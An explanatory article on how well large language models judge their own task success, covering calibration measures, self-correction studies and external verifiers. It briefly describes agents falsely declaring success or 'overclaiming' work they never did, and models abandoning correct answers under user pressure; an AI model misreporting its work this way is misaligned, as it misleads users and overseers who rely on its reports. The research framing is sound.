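# Can large language models judge their own task success, and when is an external verifier needed?

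## What does it mean for a model to judge its own success?

Self-evaluation is a large language model's judgement of whether its own work succeeded. When people read every answer, a poor self-evaluation did limited harm because the reader could check the work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that model output increasingly goes straight into software that acts on it without human review. The model's self-evaluation may then be the only signal for whether to continue, ask a person or stop.

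*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code exists, a model estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through the work, a monitoring agent estimates 78%. A reviewing agent reads the finished patch and estimates 92%, and another reviewer, instructed to look for bugs, still estimates 85%. The patch fails. Describing exactly what is wrong with these four estimates requires some terms.

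An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results, to complete a task. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes the loop: the software calls the model, carries out the actions in its output (reading a file, editing one, calling a tool), and goes round again until the task is complete or the user cancels. The record of such a run is its trajectory. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as

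$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is what a tool or the environment returned.

The ground truth is the standard that determines whether the agent did the task, which the trajectory does not settle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked". The ground truth is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a patch, it is usually a set of tests. A solution passes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. People write these standards and sometimes get them wrong. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the user better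 than the expected answer, but the evaluation counted it as a failure. Every rate defined below assumes the ground truth is correct, so mistakes in the ground truth carry over to the rates.

### Four forms of self-evaluation

An agent can judge its finished patch in four ways, and these judgements can conflict. It might stop working, which implies that the patch succeeds, give a 60% chance of success when asked for a probability, list two defects when asked for a review, and write in its summary that everything works.

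The yes/no verdict is the simplest of these, and it is most often used to decide when to stop working. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes Codex working for hours without supervision and stopping once it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. Developers also use verdicts to pick the best of several runs of an agent on the same task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that does this by extracting claims from each finished run, checking them and combining the results into a verdict. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), a model looks at the last five screenshots of a run and answers "success" or "fail", and the agent learns from that label. A wrong "success" does lasting damage because training then reinforces whatever the agent did in the failed run. In both of these systems,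 the verdict comes from a model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to decide whether a piece of work succeeded. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own work.

A stated probability carries more than a verdict, because whoever receives it can choose where to draw the line. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity for agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid I)$$

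Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task, and $I$ is the information available when the question is asked, which may be only the task description and the code, or a partial trajectory, or the finished patch. This quantity generalises P(IK), the "probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 for factual questions.

Two common ways to measure a model's confidence in its own answer are to ask the model to state it in words and to calculate it from the model's internal scores. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asks a model whether its own answer is correct, True or False, and uses the scores for the next word to compute the probability the model assigns to True. The stated and calculated confidence can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that either may be trustworthy when the other is not, and that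 users and most downstream software see only the stated confidence.

The main use of a probability is deciding when to involve a person. Patches with a low estimated probability of success could go to a human reviewer while those with a high one go through automatically, and a falling estimate during a run could end it early. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this as a decision in which an agent weighs its confidence against explicit penalties for the available choices. The equivalent for single answers is selective prediction, in which the model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains.

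A critique is text that describes what is wrong with an output so that it can be revised. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a commercial version, in which a grader compares an agent's output with a rubric, one criterion at a time, and explains which criteria failed. The agent then revises its output, for at most three rounds by default. The grader works in a separate context window (the text a model takes as input) so that the agent's earlier choices do not influence it. When a model revises using only its own criticism, with no new outside information, the process is called intrinsic self-correction. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) likewise separates self-reflection, the approach of the 2023 methods Self-Refine and Reflexion, from critique that relies on tools. Unlike a verdict, a critique can be right that a patch is broken but wrong about where, which leads the model to revise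 the wrong part.

The user reads the agent's final report. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot arm by writing code, the agent ends a run by calling a function named "done" with an account of its actions and a claim of success or failure. It never sees the verifier's verdict. A false success is a failed task that the agent declares completed. *CodeActionBench* calls this an "overclaim", but that word is better reserved for reporting work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. For example, an agent that runs the tests, misreads the output and announces a pass has produced a false success. If it announces a pass without running any tests, it has overclaimed, even if the patch works.

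An agent's report also needs to be scored separately from its work. An agent may switch on a lamp as instructed, fail to recognise that it has succeeded and wander off. An ordinary benchmark would score that run the same as one in which the lamp stayed off. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each run two scores. The first measures whether the world ended up in the required state, and the second also requires the agent's closing report to match that state. Some runs hit a step limit before the agent reports anything. *CodeActionBench* counts these separately from wrong claims because the agent's judgement in them is unknown.

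### Where the information comes from

A judgement in any of these forms can draw on three sources: the model's own knowledge, feedback from the environment, and an independent judge.

A model that judges its patch by rereading it can rely only on what it learned in training and what it can work out from the text in its context. This could still be useful if recognising a correct patch is easier than writing one.

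Feedback from the environment is what an agent gets back when it acts, such as a test result, an error message or the reply to a database query. It can contradict a confident model more reliably than rereading can. But Lin and colleagues point out that tools return noisy, partial or out-of-date observations, and that introspection on the model cannot estimate the resulting uncertainty. An agent can reduce this uncertainty by acting again, for instance by repeating the query or consulting another source.

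An independent judge, or external verifier, is anything other than the model's own judgement that decides whether its work is right, such as another model, a person, or a program like a test suite or proof checker. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong result. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, complain that writers on agents use "verification" for everything from self-critique and confidence estimates to formal proof. They require the verdict to come from a separate component from the one that produced the work, and to be binding, so that the agent cannot treat a rejection as advice. They also distinguish a gate, which is ordinary program logic such as a compiler or a pattern match, from a judge, which is a call to a model. A gate gives the same answer every time, but it cannot catch errors that its rule does not cover.

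A judge's independence from the agent is separate from the evidence it can see, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates. By default, the agent stops when it judges the work done. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command that adds a second, smaller model, which checks after every turn whether the user's condition holds. This model only reads the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so it can check a condition such as "all tests pass" only if the agent runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. Users who want a mechanical check can have a script decide instead. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares similar options for assigning training rewards: a model that reads the trajectory, code that inspects how the database changed, and a model that reads both the trajectory and the database changes.

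Writers disagree about whether a fresh copy of the same model is independent. Afoud and Wu accept one as external if its input is restricted, though they prefer a separate model. Kaddour and colleagues build their estimating agents on the same model as the coding agent and treat this as a form of self-assessment. A fresh copy has not followed the original reasoning but has the same training, so its independence probably depends on whether the errors come from that reasoning or from the training.

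Experiments on self-evaluation also differ in what information the model can use. Kaddour and colleagues give their estimating agents read-only access, so that none can look at test results. Chen and colleagues withhold any signal that an action worked, because an agent could otherwise produce a correct report by repeating what the environment had just confirmed. Figures for an agent that can run the tests are not comparable with theirs, because that agent is doing a different task.

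### Measuring the judgement: one hundred tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 30. The base rate, the share of attempts that actually succeed, is 30%. After each attempt, the model declares success or failure.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declares success | 27 | 49 | 76 |
| Model declares failure | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

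Recall is the share of real successes that the model recognises, here 27 of 30, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts as successes, here 49 of 70, or 70%. Precision is the share of declared successes that are real, here 27 of 76, or about 36%. A user who hears "done" from this agent learns very little, since the chance of success rises only from 30% to 36%. Declared failures are more informative, because 21 of the 24 are real. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right 48 times in 100, while a judge that rejected everything would be right 70 times without finding any successes.

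Precision depends on the base rate $b$ as well as on the judge:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \cdot b}{\text{recall} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. With the same recall and false positive rate on easier work, where 80% of attempts succeed, 84% of declared successes would be real. On work where 5% succeed, the figure would be 6%. Whether any of these is good enough depends on what a wrong acceptance costs.

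Probabilities need other measures. Let $p_i$ be the model's stated probability of success on task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model is calibrated if, among all the tasks to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average departure from this. It sorts the $N$ predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares, in each bin $b$ of $n_b$ predictions, the success rate with the mean confidence:

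$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Zero is best. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bins. Overconfidence is simpler, the mean estimate minus the base rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - b$$

with $b$ again the base rate.

If the model answers "30%" on all 100 tasks and succeeds on 30 of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not separate the successes from the failures. This ability is called discrimination, and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

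$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_i = p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as how often you would win a bet that a correct item has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient.

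The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. The next table compares three ways of answering on the same 100 tasks.

| Stated probability | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the 76 declared successes, 20% on the other 24 | 0.43 | +0.43 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
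| 36% on the 76, 12.5% on the other 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The AUROC of 0.60 comes from comparing each of the 30 successes with each of the 70 failures, which makes 2,100 pairs. The model scores the success higher in 27 × 21 = 567 pairs and lower in 3 × 49 = 147, and the remaining 1,386 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 567 + 693 = 1,260, which is 60% of 2,100. Changing 90% to 36% and 20% to 12.5% doesn't change the order of the tasks, so AUROC stays at 0.60 while the calibration error disappears. Even then, the Brier score is barely better than the constant answer's, because the verdicts carried little information.

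Which measure matters depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment. There is a good case for that when deciding whether to escalate, because someone who knows how much harm an error would do can set a threshold only if attempts rated 80% likely to succeed do succeed about 80% of the time. Choosing among several attempts at the same task requires only a correct ranking of those attempts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) constructs an estimator based only on how hard a question is, not on the answer. It does well on both calibration and AUROC across a mixed set of questions, but it gives every attempt at the same question the same score, so it cannot rank them.

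## Can a model improve its answer by criticising it without outside help?

A model that revises its own answer first has to judge that answer. If it misjudges, it can leave a wrong answer in place or replace a right one. Comparing accuracy before and after revision therefore indirectly tests how well the model evaluates its own answers. In 2023 several groups made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they gave the model different information.

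### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model in three roles. The model writes an answer, reads the task and the answer again to write feedback, and then rewrites the answer using that feedback. For a task $x$:

$$y_0 = M(x), \qquad f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ revisions and $f_t$ is the feedback on it. Each of the three calls has its own prompt with worked examples. The feedback prompt asks for comments that identify a specific phrase or line and propose a specific change. For example, if the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model comments that the loop is slow and suggests a formula, then writes the formula. The process ends after four revisions, or earlier if the feedback indicates that the draft is good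 enough.

The authors tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The gains varied widely, as five of GPT-4's results show.

| Task (GPT-4, 2023) | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Sentences that must contain 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
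| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first two rows are preference rates, and the others are automatic scores. All the feedback came from the model, so this is intrinsic self-correction. It barely changed the mathematics scores. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. It had solved only 74.8% of them, so it must have accepted at least three quarters of its wrong solutions. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to restrict revision to wrong solutions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.8%.

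In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to agents that can try a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and keeps up to three of these reflections in its context for the next attempt. A separate evaluator decides whether the attempt failed, using different sources of information for different tasks.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the environment signals when a task is complete. A hand-written rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than an agent without reflection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and gave the agent the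 result. The accuracy of GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51%. For Python programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran them. GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, rose from 80% to 91%.

When a model writes its own tests, it decides what to test, but running the code gives it new information. How much this helped depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, and 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

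Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests altogether in an experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt, 68% with both tests and reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. The researchers attribute the drop to the model being unable to tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and made the program worse. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, but this was the only condition close to intrinsic self-correction and the only one that scored below the baseline.

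### With and without the correct answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the experimenters checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

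| | First answer | With answer key | Without key, round 1 | Without key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so the fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 correct answers. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, but every score rises after revision with the answer key, and none rises without it.

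An answer key helps because it stops the model from changing right answers. On a multiple-choice test such as CommonsenseQA, even random guessing would raise the score if the model retried only its wrong answers. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the feedback request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy. They suggest that a good first prompt already gets the model's best answer, so asking it to find problems only adds text that steers it away from that answer.

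Huang and colleagues raise two further objections to earlier work. One is that revision takes several calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Using GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, they compared self-consistency with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

| Number of responses | Debate | Majority vote |
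|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored higher, but voting among several answers did better still with the same amount of compute, so the criticism itself seems to have added nothing. Comparing debate only with the single answer would not have shown this.

The other objection is that, in Self-Refine's task of writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use them all. The feedback prompt then asked which were missing. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%, but the revision stage had supplied part of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a version of the same model covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, and Self-Refine's feedback then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Some later researchers have adopted stricter set-ups.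 *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, runs Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts because task-specific ones can inflate its results.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model's revision can fail because the model did not find the error or because it found the error but could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to problems such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Each solution has a label marking the first step that contains a logical mistake, if there is one. People without special expertise labelled the solutions for four of the five tasks, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

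Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly identified the step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. With the most thorough method, which had the models reason at length about every step, they found more of the real mistakes but also reported many in solutions that had none.

To test repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model kept the earlier steps, generated a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. On the shuffled-objects task, this fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed only 20.4% of the wrong answers. PaLM 2 could therefore often repair a mistake when told where it was, without an explanation of what was wrong.

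This fits what Madaan and colleagues found when they read 35 failed revisions from the mathematics and code tasks. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, also concludes that feedback is the bottleneck. Kamoi and colleagues consider a test fair only if the first answer is the best the model can give with the resources available for correction. A system that searches the web only when revising fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. They also distinguish among the Reflexion experiments more finely than Huang and colleagues did, objecting to the HotpotQA results, which relied on the answer key, but accepting the game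 and programming results as correction with outside feedback.

By this standard, the survey finds no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback that it had been prompted to write. The negative results it lists include attempts by models to revise their own plans and graph colourings. The survey also finds that correction works when a model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or has been trained for correction. However, the studies that trained models to write feedback often used more than 100,000 examples.

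Intrinsic self-correction by prompting alone can work only when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate, simpler question. If it has to combine four numbers to make 24, it can check its answer by redoing the arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues think that many real tasks lack this property.

### The break-even rule

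Simple arithmetic explains why the same revision procedure can help one model and harm another. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $b$ the share of right answers that revision breaks, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. ($A$ is the base rate, for which the formulas above used the letter $b$.) The accuracy after revision is

$$A' = A(1-b) + (1-A)c$$

Subtracting $A$ gives the change:

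$$A' - A = (1-A)c - Ab$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The more accurate the model already is, the more right answers there are to break and the fewer wrong ones there are to fix.

| First accuracy $A$ | $c/b$ must exceed | Largest $b$ that perfect repair could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95.5% | 21 | 4.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

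GPT-4's result on GSM8K falls in the fourth row. To drop from 95.5% to 89.0%, it must have changed at least 6.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. That would have lowered its accuracy even if it had fixed every wrong answer. An answer key sets $b$ to zero, so any repair raises accuracy.

Solving the inequality for accuracy shows that revision helps only while $A$ is below $c/(b+c)$. For PaLM 2 on the shuffled-objects task, with the mistake's location supplied, that limit is about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. The exact limit is uncertain because $b$ was estimated from only 45 right answers.

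The authors also simulated imperfect information about where the mistake was. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers broken once the location was correct about 60–70% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a model that starts with 50% of its answers right, but one that starts at 90% would need considerably more accurate locations.

The rule connects revision to the measures of self-evaluation. The judge in the hundred-task example recognised 90% of successes and accepted 70% of failures. If the model revises only the answers it has declared failures, it revises 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If it breaks all of those right answers and fixes half of those wrong ones, $b$ is 0.10, $c$ is 0.15, and the limit is 60%. With the same judge and the same skill at repair, a model that starts at 30% would rise to 37.5%, and one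 that starts at 80% would fall to 75%.

A self-evaluation can therefore carry real information and still lead to revisions that lower accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on classification questions and then challenged each answer, with "Are you sure?" or something more forceful. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, yet all ten became less accurate, by 17 percentage points on average. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. Because its first answers were 88.4% accurate on average, it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to avoid losing accuracy, and more than that because some of the changed wrong answers would have stayed wrong. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Some of the challenges cited a teacher or a doctorate in linguistics, so this experiment measures deference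 to a user as well as self-criticism.

### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reports how many answers revision fixed and broke for five newer models, which allows a direct test of the rule. The authors chose some tasks because they expected revision to help there. In Boolean satisfiability, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 23 reasoning tasks, which the authors divide into open-answer and multiple-choice questions. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions, of which they used the multiple-choice ones that need no image. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after revision.

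| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Extra Hard, open answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
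| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

"Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the preview model during the study. All the gains in the first two rows are statistically significant. In each of the last two rows, only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite are significant.

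DeepSeek clearly improved on satisfiability, where it initially got 78.6% of the formulas right. Revision turned 0.4% of all its answers from right to wrong and 14.5% from wrong to right, while 6.8% stayed wrong. So $b$ is 0.4/78.6, or 0.5%, and $c$ is 14.5/21.3, or 68%. The ratio $c/b$ is over 100, and the rule requires only 3.7. Mistral had the highest share of all answers turned from right to wrong on this task, at 2.1%. Because it had so few right answers initially, that was 6% of them.

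Mistral's accuracy on the multiple-choice reasoning questions fell slightly after revision. Of 400 questions, it first answered 111 (27.75%) correctly. It then broke 39 of those right answers (35%) and fixed 34 of the 289 wrong ones (12%). At that starting accuracy, revision breaks even when the share fixed is 0.38 times the share broken, and Mistral's ratio was 0.34. The net loss of five questions could easily be chance, so the more notable result is that the model gave up over a third of its right answers.

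Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, abandoning 77% of its right answers and fixing 12% of its wrong ones, but its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. This was possible because 89% of its first answers were wrong, so it had few right answers to lose. The gain is weak evidence that the model can recognise its errors, since answering again from scratch might produce much the same result.

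To see which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 reasoning tasks on how easily an answer could be checked without outside information and on how much reasoning the task needs. The rank correlation with the average gain was 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean that the two orderings are identical). Recommending films, at the bottom of the list, scored low on both ratings and lost 4.3 points. One exception was logic-grid puzzles, which gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating for checkability. Working through a hard problem a second time may therefore help on its own. Stav and colleagues treat this analysis as indicative because the ratings are models' judgements.

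Two of the objections from 2023 also apply to this study. On the Extra Hard questions, the first prompt tells the model to be a "precise" answering engine and return a short string or a letter, whereas the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. Some of the gain may come from reasoning that the first prompt discouraged. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the first prompt already asks for step-by-step reasoning, three of the five gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The prompts also differ on the satisfiability problems, where only the revision prompt tells the model to check each clause in turn. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompts added no new facts or constraints, but the different instructions could still account for some of the gain. The study also does not compare revision with using the same number of calls to generate fresh answers and take a vote,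 so it cannot show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

### The 2023 verdict and reasoning models

The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is too broad for the newer models. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons in the table, and the two falls were small compared with GPT-3.5's loss of almost half its score on CommonSenseQA. But the large and consistent gains came on satisfiability, a type of task that Kamoi and colleagues had named as an exception two years earlier. On the other tasks, most first scores were below 50%, where the break-even rule is easy to meet. The narrower 2023 finding, that a model's unaided criticism is an unreliable way to improve answers it cannot easily check, still looks right. Someone deciding whether to add a revision step would do better to measure $b$ and $c$ on a sample of their own tasks than to rely on either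 result.

Counting how often the model changes its answer can also help, because a model that rewrites nearly everything is not judging what needs revision. In a word-association game in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Reasoning models complicate the question because they write a long text before answering and may check and revise their work within it. Kamoi and colleagues note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its 2024 reasoning model, to recognise its mistakes and try other strategies. Such training is closer to their condition about training than to prompting a model to check its answer. Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, so outside feedback can shape a model during training even when none is available as it answers.

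For such a model, the "first answer" in these experiments is already a revised one. A further round of revision should therefore help less, because the first accuracy is higher, which raises the ratio that revision must exceed, and because the remaining errors are ones the model's own checking has already missed. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini Pro's smaller gains, along with the limited room for improvement, but they did not test it separately.

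Gemini 3 Pro's figures are at least consistent with it. When the model criticised and rewrote its answers to the open-answer reasoning questions, it broke only 0.5% of the right ones but fixed only 9% of the wrong ones.

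## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing it?

Revision helped most consistently on satisfiability, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes a class of such problems. A standard example is graph colouring, in which each point (vertex) of a network must be given one of a few colours so that no line (edge) joins two vertices of the same colour. With 14 vertices and three colours, there are $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, colourings. If the graph has 17 edges, checking a colouring takes 17 comparisons.

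Graph colouring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a method that solves every problem in NP in polynomial time. This difference between checking and solving does not by itself show that a language model will judge answers to such problems better than it writes them.

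In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that checking an answer need not be easier for a model than producing it, even when checking takes an algorithm fewer steps. Complexity theory counts the steps of an algorithm, and a model does not necessarily run one. If the model does something closer to approximate retrieval from its training data, a task's complexity should hardly affect its performance, and a check that is short for a program could still be hard for the model.

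Even a model that checks the edges one by one can misread some of them. If it judged each edge correctly 98% of the time, it would judge all 17 correctly only 71% of the time, and a single error is enough to make it reject a correct colouring.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four sets of 100 problems. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours a small graph using the minimum number of colours needed. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, it lists the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms disguised, so that the model gets no hints from familiar words.

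GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate call prompted GPT-4 to check it. If the check passed, the system returned the answer. Otherwise, it added the criticism to a prompt containing all the earlier attempts and prompted GPT-4 again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier, which is a program that evaluates the arithmetic, checks the edges or simulates the plan. They varied how much feedback this program gave the model. In the last condition it gave none, and GPT-4 received the original prompt again until an answer passed or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

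| | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error named | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four sets, though by only a few problems on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld. The sound verifier raised the score on all four. Repeating the prompt worked about as well as giving feedback, so most of the gain came from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little, but it did matter on Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty move raised the score from 60% to 87%. Taking the most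 common of 15 answers, with no verifier, gave almost the same scores as a single answer.

A separate experiment tested only how well GPT-4 checks answers, using a mixture of its own answers and ones the researchers constructed. GPT-4 gave its verdict either directly or after reasoning step by step.

| | Right answers rejected, direct | Wrong answers accepted, direct | Right answers rejected, step by step | Wrong answers accepted, step by step |
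|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 72.8% | 3.2% |

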